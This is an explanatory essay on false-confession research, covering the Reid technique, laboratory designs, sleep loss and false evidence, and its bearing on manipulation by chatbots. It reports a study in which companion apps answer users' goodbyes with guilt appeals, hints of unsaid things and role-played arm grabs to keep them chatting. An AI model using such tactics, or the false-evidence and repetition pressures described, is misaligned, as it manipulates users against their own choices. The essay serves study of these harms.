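# What False-Confession Research Shows About Manipulation by Conversational AI

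## False confessions and how they are studied

A false confession is a person's admission to a crime they did not commit, often with a detailed account of how it happened. Cases go back centuries. In the Salem witch trials of 1692, 55 of the accused confessed. In 1819, a Vermont court sentenced two brothers, Stephen and Jesse Boorn, to death for murdering their brother-in-law. Both had confessed under interrogation, and Stephen was waiting to hang when the supposed victim turned up alive in another state. Hugo Münsterberg, an early psychologist, wrote a chapter on untrue confessions in a 1908 book, but according to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 review of the field by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, little further work followed until the late 1960s.

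American police in the early twentieth century often beat suspects or kept them from sleeping. In Brown v. Mississippi (1936), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of three men who had confessed after being beaten, and police departments moved towards psychological methods. Researchers today therefore mostly study how one person can talk another into saying something false, and sometimes believing it, through questions, claims, pressure and sympathy. Conversational AI (chatbots and other systems that reply in ordinary language) raises the related question of what such a system can lead its user to say or believe when its replies serve an aim that the user does not know about.

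### Types of false confession

Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types in 1985, and most researchers still start from their scheme.

A *voluntary* false confession is one made without pressure from the police. After Charles Lindbergh's infant son was kidnapped in 1932, about 200 people came forward to confess. Some people who confess voluntarily want notoriety or punishment, and others cannot tell fact from fantasy, but the most common motive is probably to protect the real culprit. In a 2014 study of young detainees that Kassin and colleagues cite, 17% said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they had done it to protect someone.

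People who make a *compliant* false confession know it is untrue but give in to pressure, usually to leave the interrogation, avoid a harsher punishment or gain something the questioner has promised or hinted at. People who make an *internalised* false confession have come to believe, at least for a time, that it may be true, and some go on to form false memories of the crime.

*False Confessions*, a critical review by Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski that appeared online in late 2024, departs from this scheme and lists five types. It treats confessing to protect someone as a separate type and adds the "leverage" confession, in which police use several suspects' statements against one another and an innocent suspect admits a small role because a friend's testimony looks too strong to contest.

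The mix of types depends heavily on which group is studied. In a survey of Scottish prisoners by the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, 33% reported having falsely confessed at least once. Of those, more than 62% said they did so mainly to cover for someone else, and only 4% said they had wanted to end the contact with police. Most of their offences were non-violent, and nobody could check the answers. Police pressure is far more prominent among people whom courts later cleared. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) offers two reasons for the difference. Investigators often see through a voluntary confession before trial, and people who confessed to protect a friend, or who got a mild sentence, have little wish to reopen the case. Exoneration databases therefore mainly record false confessions produced by police questioning in serious cases.

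### Proof and numbers

Steven Drizin and Richard Leo, who collected 125 American cases from 1971 to 2002, described four ways to prove a confession false. It may turn out that no crime took place, as with the Boorns. The confessor may have been somewhere else at the time and physically unable to commit the crime. Police may catch the real culprit and find no connection to the confessor. Or a forensic test, such as DNA from blood or semen, may rule the confessor out.

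Welner and colleagues accept much the same tests but want cases in which neither the prosecution nor the defense disputes innocence. They say the 125 cases include false guilty pleas, statements that fell short of a confession, and even people who insist they never confessed. This matters because other researchers have used the same collection for figures on how long interrogations last. A stricter collection would be smaller and have fewer doubtful cases, but nobody has yet assembled one.

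The databases differ considerably on the share of exonerations that involve false confessions. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA testing to reopen convictions, found that false confessions had contributed to nearly 30% of DNA exonerations in the United States, including cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the exoneree. A newer list from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has 455 DNA exonerations, of which more than 100, or 22% or slightly more, involved a false confession. The National Registry of Exonerations covers American exonerations of every kind since 1989, with or without DNA evidence, and the share there is 13%. In 2024 alone, 15% involved false confessions and 72% involved perjury or false accusation, according to MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news service. One case can count in several categories.

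The European Registry of Exonerations began in 2024. False confessions featured in 30% of its 115 cases when Irish Legal News' *Submissions invited to new European Registry of Exonerations* announced the project, and in 37% of 136 when Kassin and colleagues wrote. By May 2026, Schneider and colleagues counted 51 of 144, or 35.4%. They warn that the registry's founders all specialise in false confessions and may therefore have heard of more such cases. They also had to work from public sources, which over-represent murders that made the news. In all three databases, the share is higher among homicide cases.

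Each of these percentages is a share of known wrongful convictions, not the chance that an innocent suspect will confess. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, caution against reading registry data as prevalence. The registries leave out people whom police or prosecutors cleared before trial, people who took a plea deal and never had their case reviewed, and people who confessed to a military investigator or a shop's security staff. Leo told Crime + Investigation that no government database lets researchers draw a random sample of interrogations and see how many ended in a confession, true or false.

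*Recalibrating the risk of false confession wrongful convictions* (Mourtgos and Adams, 2026) uses simulation to estimate the probability that lawful interrogation tactics lead to a wrongful conviction through a false confession. It combines the available evidence across a wide range of assumptions, and its median estimates cluster near 1%. This is far below 13% or 30%, but it would still mean 1,000 wrongful convictions in every 100,000 such interrogations. The estimate also leaves out false confessions that were caught before conviction. It deserves only modest trust because it is built from other estimates, but the reasoning behind it is sound, since calculating a failure rate also requires counting the interrogations that went right.

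### The Reid technique

Accusatorial questioning assumes guilt and aims at a confession. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, which John E. Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s and the two described in a 1962 manual. Kassin and colleagues call it the most influential approach in American policing and say that hundreds of thousands of investigators have trained in it. Welner and colleagues cite a 2024 national survey in which 31.8% of agencies used Reid for training, and conclude that it is less pervasive than its critics suggest. These claims can both be true, because other courses teach similar tactics and officers without Reid training use them. Wicklander-Zulawski, a large training firm, stopped teaching the method in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

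The procedure begins with a non-accusatory interview, which the investigator uses to decide whom to interrogate. The investigator asks 15 to 20 questions meant to provoke telling behaviour and watches for signs of lying, such as slouching, looking away or being unwilling to guess who did it. These signs are unreliable. Across many experiments, ordinary people tell lies from truth with about 54% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and training and experience don't significantly improve this. As a result, many innocent people are selected for interrogation.

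If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows in private, preferably in a small, bare room. The investigator begins by stating flatly that the suspect did it. When the suspect denies this, the investigator interrupts, counters objections and picks apart alibis. The investigator may also present evidence, including, in the United States, evidence that does not exist. These moves make denial more stressful and make it seem less likely to work.

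At the same time, the investigator makes it easier to confess. The investigator may show sympathy and offer a "theme", a story in which the act was an accident, was provoked, or was something anyone might have done. Researchers call this minimization. The theme leads up to what the manual calls the alternative question, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Both answers are admissions. Once the suspect picks the milder one, the investigator works to turn that admission into a full, detailed narrative. Since the 1990s, British police have been taught to use the PEACE model to obtain an account rather than a confession.

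### Two laboratory designs and two measures

Case archives show what happened before a false confession, but not what the same suspect would have done under different questioning. To test the effect of questioning, psychologists accuse volunteers of something in the laboratory and vary the questioning. Most of these experiments use one of two designs.

Kassin and Katherine Kiechel published the computer-crash design in 1996. A participant works at a computer after being warned not to press a certain key. The computer crashes, and the experimenter falsely accuses the participant of pressing the key and asks them to sign a written confession. In some sessions but not others, a confederate (an actor working for the researchers) claims to have seen the participant press it. Every signed confession is false because all the participants are innocent, but they can doubt themselves because it is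 possible to press a key without noticing.

The cheating design, introduced by Melissa Russano and colleagues in 2005, adds guilty participants. Participants solve problems and are forbidden to help one another on some of them. A confederate gets some participants to help anyway and doesn't ask the others. The experimenter then accuses all of them of cheating and tries to get a signed confession. Some participants hear an explicit promise of leniency, some hear remarks that play down the cheating, some hear both, and some hear neither. Helping another person is a deliberate act, so innocent participants in this design have less reason to doubt their memory. Because the researchers know who cheated, they can compare true confessions with false ones.

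The standard measure for that comparison is *diagnosticity*, the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain questions lead 45 of 100 guilty people and 10 of 100 innocent people to confess. The diagnosticity is 45 ÷ 10, or 4.5. If added pressure raises the figures to 60 and 20, the diagnosticity falls to 60 ÷ 20, or 3. The pressure has produced more true confessions, but each confession is weaker evidence of guilt.

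How much weaker depends on the proportion of suspects who are innocent, which is one of the things Mourtgos and Adams say laboratory ratios leave out. Suppose police use the second method, with its diagnosticity of 3. If half of all suspects are innocent, 100 suspects yield 30 true confessions and 10 false ones, so a quarter of the confessions are false. If only one suspect in ten is innocent, they yield 54 true confessions and 2 false ones, and the false share drops below 4%. The first interview, which relies on cues such as slouching and averted eyes, matters because it helps determine what proportion of the suspects interrogated are innocent.

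The *odds ratio* compares the odds of an outcome under two conditions. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. In the example, pressure led 20 of 100 innocent people to confess, so the odds were 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. With plain questions, the odds were 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.11. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The number of false confessions only doubled, so an odds ratio of 2.25 does not mean "2.25 times as many". The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the two rates grows as the outcome becomes more common.

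### The dispute over realism

Welner and colleagues argue that experiments in which students are accused of crashing a computer reveal very little about murder suspects. They examined the 29 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) that had found accusatorial methods to raise the risk of false confession. Of these studies, 23 used students, and none involved a real suspect, investigator or crime. In another experiment they cite, mock suspects received a cinema ticket for taking part and a second one if they convinced the questioner of their innocence, a much weaker reason to hold out than the prospect of life in prison.

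They add that in a real interrogation both sides adjust to each other. The officer breaks off to consult colleagues or check a claim, and the suspect tries to win the officer over. A scripted accusation captures little of that. As evidence from real suspects, they cite a 2021 survey of inmates by Hayley Cleary and Ray Bull. Neither the length of the interrogation nor the use of restraints was associated with confessing, but suspects who had arrived intending to confess were far more likely to do so. The survey supports their argument less than it seems to, because it counted confessions of any kind, and most people who arrive intending to confess are presumably guilty. A factor could have a large effect on the innocent minority without changing the overall confession rate.

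Kassin and colleagues base their conclusions on agreement between three methods, since an artefact of student samples should not also appear in the files of convicted people. Proven false confessions involve real stakes, which experiments lack. Innocent people have confessed to murder, and certain tactics appear repeatedly in the records. Field studies, in which researchers watch live or recorded interrogations or survey officers and suspects, show that police use these tactics. Experiments vary one tactic at a time, so they can show that it makes a difference.

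If police use a tactic in most interrogations, it will appear in most false confessions whether or not it contributes to them. The case files are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, and the causal claim depends mainly on the experiments. These could overestimate or underestimate the effect in real cases. Higher stakes should make innocent people more resistant, while long custody and real fear should wear them down, and experimenters may not threaten volunteers with prison to test which effect is stronger. The laboratory odds ratios are good evidence that a tactic pushes innocent people towards confessing, but they don't reliably estimate how many suspects in a murder inquiry would give way.

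The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Welner and colleagues agree that explicit promises of leniency and threats of violence contribute to false confessions, and that some innocent suspects have confessed after being falsely told they had failed a polygraph, or lie-detector test. They mainly dispute the wider claims about isolation, sympathetic excuses and other kinds of invented evidence.

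Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Michael Welner is a forensic psychiatrist, and Theresa Janusewski works at the same consulting practice, The Forensic Panel. Matt DeLisi is at Iowa State University. The practice advertises that Welner has consulted on scores of disputed and undisputed confessions over three decades, and its *Interview with Dr. Michael Welner on False Confessions* (2011) mentions testimony in many federal and state courts. The three declared no conflicts of interest, and the only funding they acknowledge is from Iowa State's library, for open access. In January 2025, the company that sells the Reid technique put the review on its website, where it is credited to only two of the three, as Welner and DeLisi (2025), *False Confessions*. The site also hosts Welner's *The Assessment of Disputed Confessions* (2024). This doesn't mean the company paid for the articles,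 but it does show that their conclusions suit the company. Kassin and colleagues are reviewing a literature they did much to build, including the crash and cheating experiments and the standard test of suggestibility.

### Manipulation, and the link to conversational AI

Interrogators influence people in several ways at once, and only some of them count as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines *persuasion* as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. In its terms, *rational persuasion* has an open goal and uses facts and reasons, so it succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Deception*, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of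 manipulation. *Coercion* is separate from manipulation and forcibly narrows a person's choices.

An officer can use several kinds of influence within an hour of a single interrogation. Showing a suspect genuine camera footage is giving a reason, threatening to hurt them is coercion, and inventing a fingerprint is deception. A sympathetic excuse may contain no false statement or threat and still lead the suspect to expect leniency that nobody has offered. Checking a police or chatbot transcript only for lies would miss this.

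Manipulation in this sense also needs two parties. Akbulut and colleagues call it "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", because an attempt succeeds only if it changes a particular person's mind. Researchers therefore cannot measure it from a model's output alone. In the team's experiments, some participants exchanged at least five turns with a language model, while a control group read static information cards. The team recorded how often the model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with the control group.

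A detective and a chatbot can each keep adapting what they say to a person's last answer, which a poster or a television advertisement cannot do. Interrogation research has decades of evidence on what such a questioner can do to people who have good reason to resist. Some of the same effects have been measured in people talking with chatbots. Others are so far only inferred from police interrogations, and those inferences are weakest where the settings differ most. A chatbot cannot detain or arrest anyone, and the user can close the chat. However, volunteers in laboratory studies have little at stake and are free to leave, which makes these studies a poor model of a murder inquiry but a closer match for chatbot use.

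## How pressure makes people admit what they know is false

A suspect who makes a compliant false confession knows they are innocent, so faulty memory can't explain it. Psychologists treat the confession as a choice between two bad outcomes that arrive at different times. Denial brings more questioning straight away, while confessing ends the questioning but may lead to a conviction months later. People tend to give an outcome less weight the further off it is. This tendency, called temporal discounting, is stronger in adolescents and under stress.

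The immediate gain from confessing can be very small. Kassin and colleagues list cases in which people confessed so they could sleep, make a phone call, go home or feed a drug habit. The 125 cases in Drizin and Leo (2004), *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, include that of an 11-year-old boy whose story a newspaper later ran under the headline "I Confessed So I Could Leave".

The later consequences of confessing may also seem less serious to an innocent person than to a guilty one, because innocent people expect the truth to come out. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations, four of them on videotape. They retracted their confessions immediately, as one would expect of people who had never believed them. They were convicted anyway, and it took 13 years to clear them.

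### From isolation to a full account

Investigators who use the Reid technique learn to separate the suspect from friends, family and familiar surroundings, which the manual says provides privacy and prevents distraction. Kassin and colleagues consider isolation a deprivation in itself, because people under stress seek company and benefit from it physically. In one experiment they cite, a physical stressor raised blood pressure and cortisol (a stress hormone) more in people who were alone than in people with a supportive companion. A suspect who is alone has more stress to escape and no friend there to suggest asking for a lawyer.

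As the investigator blocks each denial, the suspect gradually learns that denying the crime only prolongs the questioning. Many suspects resist at first. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage model in which the threat first moves people to resist and the effort of resisting then wears them down. Confrontation also makes suspects less cooperative, and an investigator may respond to resistance by pressing harder and for longer. Innocent suspects, who have every reason to resist, may therefore face more pressure.

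The investigator can get a confession in steps. Once the suspect has answered the "alternative question" by picking the milder version of the crime, a flat denial would contradict their own words, and the investigator can go on to ask when, where and how. Research on persuasion has found the same pattern in ordinary life, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

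Kassin and colleagues compare this sequence to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the first published experiment, 65% went all the way to 450 volts. Like a suspect, each volunteer was alone in a specially designed room with an authority figure, had agreed at the start to take part, and was deceived about what was happening. The experimenter's demands also rose in steps, as an interrogator's do on the way to a full narrative confession.

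This argument rests on resemblance, so it can't show that the same causes are at work in both cases. Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting a stranger, while a suspect who confesses is hurting themselves. Still, the comparison helps answer why an innocent person didn't just stop, a question jurors often ask. When each request goes only slightly beyond the last, there may be no obvious place to stop.

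### Near and distant consequences in the laboratory

In *Temporal discounting* (2012), Stephanie Madon and colleagues directly tested how people choose between immediate and later consequences. They asked 81 students about past crimes and unethical acts, and attached one consequence to admitting an act and another to denying it. The immediate consequence was a long set of repetitive questions. The later one was a meeting with a police officer, several weeks away, to discuss the answers in detail. According to Iowa State University, where the team worked, the students shifted their answers to avoid the repetitive questions, even though they knew this made the police meeting more likely.

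The researchers ran a second experiment, with 143 students, to test whether those in the first may have just disliked repetitive questions more than meeting a police officer. They swapped the timing, so that the officer would see students right after the interview and the repetitive questions would come weeks later. This time the students answered in ways that got them out of meeting the officer. Since only the timing of the two consequences had changed, it must have made the difference.

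The researchers could not tell which admissions were true. A student who admitted something to escape boredom may well have done it. The experiments show that immediate consequences affect what people will admit, but they do not measure how often people confess falsely. Heemskerk and colleagues summarise later experiments in which people were more short-sighted when the future consequence was more distant or less certain, when they were tired, and when the questioning lasted longer.

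One popular theory is that resistance fades because self-control draws on a limited supply, which an interrogation uses up. Heemskerk and colleagues tested this by asking 154 students about minor misdeeds and another 486 about more serious ones, such as assault and vandalism. In the interrogation group, every denial led to 32 repetitive questions, while frequent admissions meant a meeting with a police officer. Each student in a second group was matched with one in the interrogation group and got the same repetitive questions regardless of their own answers, so they faced the tedium without the dilemma. A control group faced neither.

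Afterwards, the students worked on anagrams that, unknown to them, had no solution. The researchers used how long the students kept trying as a measure of remaining self-control. Across both experiments, the interrogation group lasted 8.5 minutes on average, the tedium-only group 10.0 and the control group 10.9. The difference between the interrogation and control groups was statistically significant, but tedium alone had no significant effect. The dilemma had a significant effect of its own only when the researchers excluded participants who had grown suspicious. Students who had struggled with the anagrams before the interview didn't admit to more misdeeds.

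This is weak support for the theory, and Heemskerk and colleagues acknowledge growing doubts about whether laboratory tasks of this kind drain self-control at all. But the argument that people confess out of short-sightedness doesn't depend on that theory. Madon's students gave up a distant advantage for a near one in a fairly ordinary interview, without being exhausted first.

### Hours and lost sleep

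Police interrogations usually last about 30 minutes to 2 hours, according to observational studies in the United States and Britain. In a survey, 631 North American investigators estimated, on average, that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours and the longest 4.2 hours. The Reid manual recommends no more than four hours.

Proven false confessions tend to follow much longer interrogations. Kassin and colleagues say that Drizin and Leo had recorded times for 47 of their cases, with a mean of 16.3 hours from start to finish, including any breaks. Reid's *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession was coerced?* (2011), from the company that sells the technique, reproduces the breakdown with 44 cases, and the published percentages fit that number better. Seven interrogations took less than 6 hours, 15 took 6 to 12, 17 took 12 to 24, and five took more than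 a day. The median was 12 hours, six times the top of the usual range. It is a better guide than the mean, which a few extremely long cases pull upwards.

Reid uses these figures to dispute the idea that a confession after more than six hours must be coerced, arguing that the median was twice as long. This argument is weak because the median length of interrogations that produced false confessions doesn't show when the danger begins, and 37 of the 44 interrogations ran past six hours.

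The table, like other case files, has no comparison group. Proven false confessions come disproportionately from murder cases, where police probably question all suspects for longer. Innocent suspects who hold out also lengthen their own interrogations, so some of the extra time may result from their resistance rather than cause the confession. Only about a third of the 125 cases had a recorded interrogation length. The archive gives good reason to suspect that long interrogations contribute to false confessions, but any case for legal time limits also needs experiments.

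Long interrogations often run into the night. The review *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* gives the example of Danial Williams, a sailor and one of the "Norfolk Four", who falsely confessed to a murder between 5 and 6 in the morning after 11 hours of questioning. A suspect needs to pay attention, hold back impulses and foresee consequences, and lack of sleep makes all three harder.

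*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether sleep deprivation makes people more likely to sign a false statement. The researchers adapted the computer-crash design for 88 students at Michigan State University. Over several sessions, the students repeatedly read warnings that pressing the Escape key could destroy the study's data. The key sits in the corner of the keyboard, so an accidental press was unlikely. About a week after the first session, half the students slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms while the other half stayed up all night under supervision. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to read a summary of their time in the laboratory and type their name to confirm it. The summary falsely said that the student had pressed Escape during their first visit. Anyone who refused to sign immediately saw the statement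 again, with another request to sign.

After one request, 8 of the 44 rested students (18%) and 22 of the 44 sleep-deprived students (50%) had signed, an odds ratio of 4.5. This estimate is imprecise because the groups were small (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). After both requests, 39% of the rested students and 68% of the sleep-deprived students had signed.

In a separate comparison, the odds of signing were also 4.5 times as high among students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale as among those who gave lower ratings, regardless of which group they were in. This second figure is a correlation, since the researchers controlled who went to bed but not how sleepy each person felt. Sleep loss had a larger effect on students who had given quick, intuitive, wrong answers to a set of logic puzzles.

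When asked again, a quarter of the rested students who had refused to sign (nine of 36) did so almost at once. Eight of the 22 sleep-deprived students who had refused also signed. The researchers hadn't offered any new evidence or made a threat. No group got time to reconsider without a second request, so the effect of repetition alone is uncertain.

Signing in this experiment was very different from confessing to murder. The students didn't know what would follow from signing, and they didn't have to invent a story about what they had done. Some may have signed because they had begun to wonder whether they really had pressed the key, rather than only to comply. All of them were innocent, so the experiment can't show whether sleep loss also increases true confessions or how it affects diagnosticity.

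### The interrogation room and the chat window

A conversation with a chatbot shares some features with a police interrogation, but the most important difference is that the user can leave. A suspect in custody may see confession as the only way to stop the questioning. Because a chatbot user can simply close the window, they have much less reason to say something false just to end the conversation.

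The stakes are also usually lower with a chatbot than in a police interrogation. Someone who gives in to a chatbot might lose money, reveal something private or accept a false claim, but is unlikely to go to prison for it. Lower stakes reduce both the pressure to give in and the motive to resist. People may still have to choose between relief now and consequences later, for example if agreeing to a purchase is the quickest way to end an awkward exchange. We can only infer from Madon's experiments whether they would respond to that choice as her students did.

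A chatbot's lack of legal power may matter less than it seems. Many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed an experimenter who had no legal power over them, even though they could have walked out. But those experiments don't show whether people would defer to a chatbot as they did to a scientist in a laboratory.

Isolation is a closer match in one respect. In the opinion article *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) points out that each conversation with a chatbot is private. He goes too far in saying that nobody ever audits these conversations, since companies can store and review them. But as in an interrogation room, there is usually no third person present to object. Unlike a suspect, whom police can prevent from doing so, a chatbot user can ask a friend or look something up at any point.

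Because users are free to leave, the moment of leaving is a natural place to look for pressure. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

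The researchers audited six popular companion apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers judged 374 of 1,000 replies from five of the apps to be manipulative, with shares ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, appeals to guilt, and hints at something the user would miss. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, were manipulative, so a companion app can evidently operate without these tactics.

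To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. The participants then had to send a goodbye, and each received one of six replies at random. They could then press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
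|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint, which plays on the fear of missing out, kept them longest, and the plea meant to cause guilt had the smallest effect. Judging by participants' ratings of their own feelings, they seem to have stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than guilt or enjoyment.

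The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One participant, after the companion "grabbed" them, offered to come back later that evening. This resembles compliance, since people went along with the conversation for a while without changing their minds about leaving.

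The effect was also small, an average of 26 to 82 extra seconds. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have minded staying. Most people would also ask about a promised "one more thing", whoever promised it. The experiment shows that a chatbot's reply can delay someone's exit, but it did not test whether a chatbot can get a person to say something they know is false.

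Unlike a suspect who resents being questioned, an app user can leave, so pressure that is too obvious can also backfire. In a later experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using an app that answered a goodbye in one of these ways, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for a neutral reply, 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the plea and 43 for the hint. If people behave as they predict, crude pressure will drive users away, but the hint, which was the most effective tactic in the chat experiment, will drive away no more users than a neutral reply.

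De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the length of the conversation mattered. They had 1,160 adults talk with the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the companion then gave either a neutral reply or the hint. The hint worked equally well after both lengths. This is weak evidence about wearing people down, because 15 minutes is short even for an ordinary interrogation, and curiosity doesn't need much time to build. The researchers leave open whether much longer or more intimate conversations would strengthen appeals to guilt.

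Fatigue may give a chatbot an advantage over a detective, who eventually gets tired and goes home. A chatbot is available all night and can repeat a request any number of times. Frenda's results suggest that a sleepy user would be more likely to accept a false statement, especially when asked again. This is an inference, because the students were in a laboratory, watched by research staff, with a formal statement in front of them. Researchers could test it fairly easily by randomly varying how often a chatbot repeats a false claim about something the user has done, and recording the user's sleepiness on the same 7-point scale.

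## How false evidence produces admissions, beliefs and memories

In the sleep experiment, students signed a false statement without being shown any proof. American police can present a suspect with false evidence, because the Supreme Court made it lawful in Frazier v. Cupp (1969) for officers to lie about the evidence. A detective may falsely say that the victim's blood was on the suspect's pillow, that phone records put the suspect at the scene, or that a friend has withdrawn an alibi. According to Kassin and colleagues, there seems to be no limit on the number or size of these lies.

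This tactic, the false-evidence ploy, can lead suspects who are certain of their innocence to decide that nobody will believe them and confess to get out of the room. Other innocent suspects may begin to think that the evidence is right and their memory is wrong. This can happen only if they cannot disprove the claim and have some explanation for why they remember nothing.

In two American murder cases, false evidence led suspects to think they might have killed their parents and forgotten it. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood and called for help. After hours of accusations and denials, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father was actually still in a coma and died soon afterwards. Tankleff began to wonder whether he had blacked out, and he confessed. It took 18 years to clear him. Gary Gauger,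 who was 41, found his parents stabbed to death on the family farm. Detectives falsely told him that they had blood-soaked clothes from his bedroom and that he had failed a polygraph. Gauger concluded that he must have killed his parents while drunk and forgotten it. He spent five years in prison, some on death row, before courts convicted two members of a motorcycle gang.

### A false witness and a doctored video

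Kassin and Kiechel created the computer-crash design to test whether false evidence can have this effect on innocent people, and published the results in 1996 as *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*. At first, all the students denied pressing the forbidden key. When the confederate said she had seen nothing, 48% signed the confession, compared with 94% when she claimed to have seen them press it.

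Signing a confession doesn't show whether the person believes it, so the researchers also had a second confederate ask the students privately what had happened. They counted a student as believing in their own guilt only if the student said so without qualification, so "I may have hit the key" did not count. By this standard, 55% of the students whom the witness had accused believed they had hit the key.

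Kassin and Kiechel also varied how fast the students had to type. Compared with slow typists who faced no witness, fast typists who faced the false witness were more likely to sign a confession, believe they were guilty, and invent details of how it had happened. People typing fast remember only vaguely which keys they pressed, so they have less basis for disputing a confident witness. This fits the idea that false evidence works best where people can't check it against their own memory. But it also limits how far the experiment applies to murder suspects, since few people could kill someone without knowing it. In a real interrogation, the suspect's missing memory has to be explained some other way, such as by a blackout or repression.

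Other researchers have found the same effect when confessing would cost participants money, and when participants were accused of deliberate cheating. Kassin and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues, which found that the odds of a false confession were 2.88 times as high with false evidence as with direct questioning, and 4.34 times as high as with information-gathering interviewing.

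A video is harder to dismiss than a witness, who might be mistaken. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) had people play a computerised gambling game, then falsely accused them of cheating when they returned later that day. The researchers had edited real footage so that the player appeared to take money from the "bank" during a losing round. Two experiments tested the effects of seeing the fake video and of only being told that a video existed. According to Kassin and colleagues, all the participants who faced the doctored footage confessed, and most came to believe they were guilty.

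When everyone confesses, the confession rate can't be used to distinguish strong evidence from very strong evidence, so the change in belief is the more useful result. The accusation was also mild, about a few clicks in a game. In 2008, making such a video took editing software and some skill, and few people would have expected anyone to fake one. People who know that video can be generated may be more suspicious now, but general suspicion isn't enough to determine whether a particular video is false.

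### Why a bluff can work on an innocent person

Interrogators can also *bluff*, pretending that evidence exists and will soon be tested without claiming that it points to the suspect. They might say, for instance, that samples from the victim have gone to a laboratory. In theory, this should put pressure only on the guilty, because innocent people know that the test won't incriminate them and have no reason to confess. The Reid manual dismisses as absurd the idea that innocent people would trust alleged evidence over their own knowledge of what they did.

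Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin suspected that the opposite could happen, partly because of cases like Todd Johnson's. Police questioned Johnson for 19 hours about his wife's death and told him that they had found blood in his car and would send it for DNA testing. Johnson knew the blood could not be hers. He confessed, later explaining that he was exhausted and believed the test would prove his innocence. A jury acquitted him.

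Perillo and Kassin tested the idea in a series of experiments published in 2011 and summarised by The Journalist's Resource, a research digest for reporters. The first experiment used the computer-crash design with 71 students in five groups. In the bluff group, the experimenter said that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke, but that only her professor had the password, so she would have to find him first. She did not say what the recording would show.

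When the experimenter used no tactic, 27% of students signed the confession. With a false witness, 79% signed, and with the bluff, 87% did. The groups had only 13 to 15 students each, so the difference between 79% and 87% means little, but both rates were far above 27%. In another group, the confederate truthfully said that the student's hands had been nowhere near the key. In that group 36% signed, so the confederate's support did not measurably protect students.

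Across all five groups, only seven of the 71 students came to believe that they had pressed the key. Perillo and Kassin therefore ran a second experiment with 38 students and asked them afterwards why they had signed or refused. In the bluff group 74% signed, compared with a published 47% in the control group. The control figure should probably be 42%, the only number that fits the reported total and the test statistic. None of the 38 students believed they had pressed the key. Three quarters of those who signed after the bluff mentioned the recording as a reason. One explained that signing would turn out all right because a check would show that he or she hadn't pressed the key.

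A promise of future proof makes a confession seem temporary. The innocent person gets immediate relief, as in Madon's experiments, and expects to escape the later consequences when someone looks at the recording. Because this depends on innocent people's faith that the truth will come out, police could have the same effect even if they truthfully tell a suspect that they are waiting for DNA results.

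The third experiment used the cheating design, so some participants were guilty. The experimenter told half the students that a hidden camera had filmed the session but that a technician would not be in for several hours.

| | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No bluff | 87% | 0% |
| Bluff | 93% | 50% |

Diagnosticity was only 1.86 with the bluff. The ratio can't be calculated for students who weren't bluffed, because no innocent student among them confessed. Nearly all the guilty students confessed even without the bluff, so it could hardly raise the number of true confessions. The experiment therefore measured the bluff's harm much better than its possible benefit.

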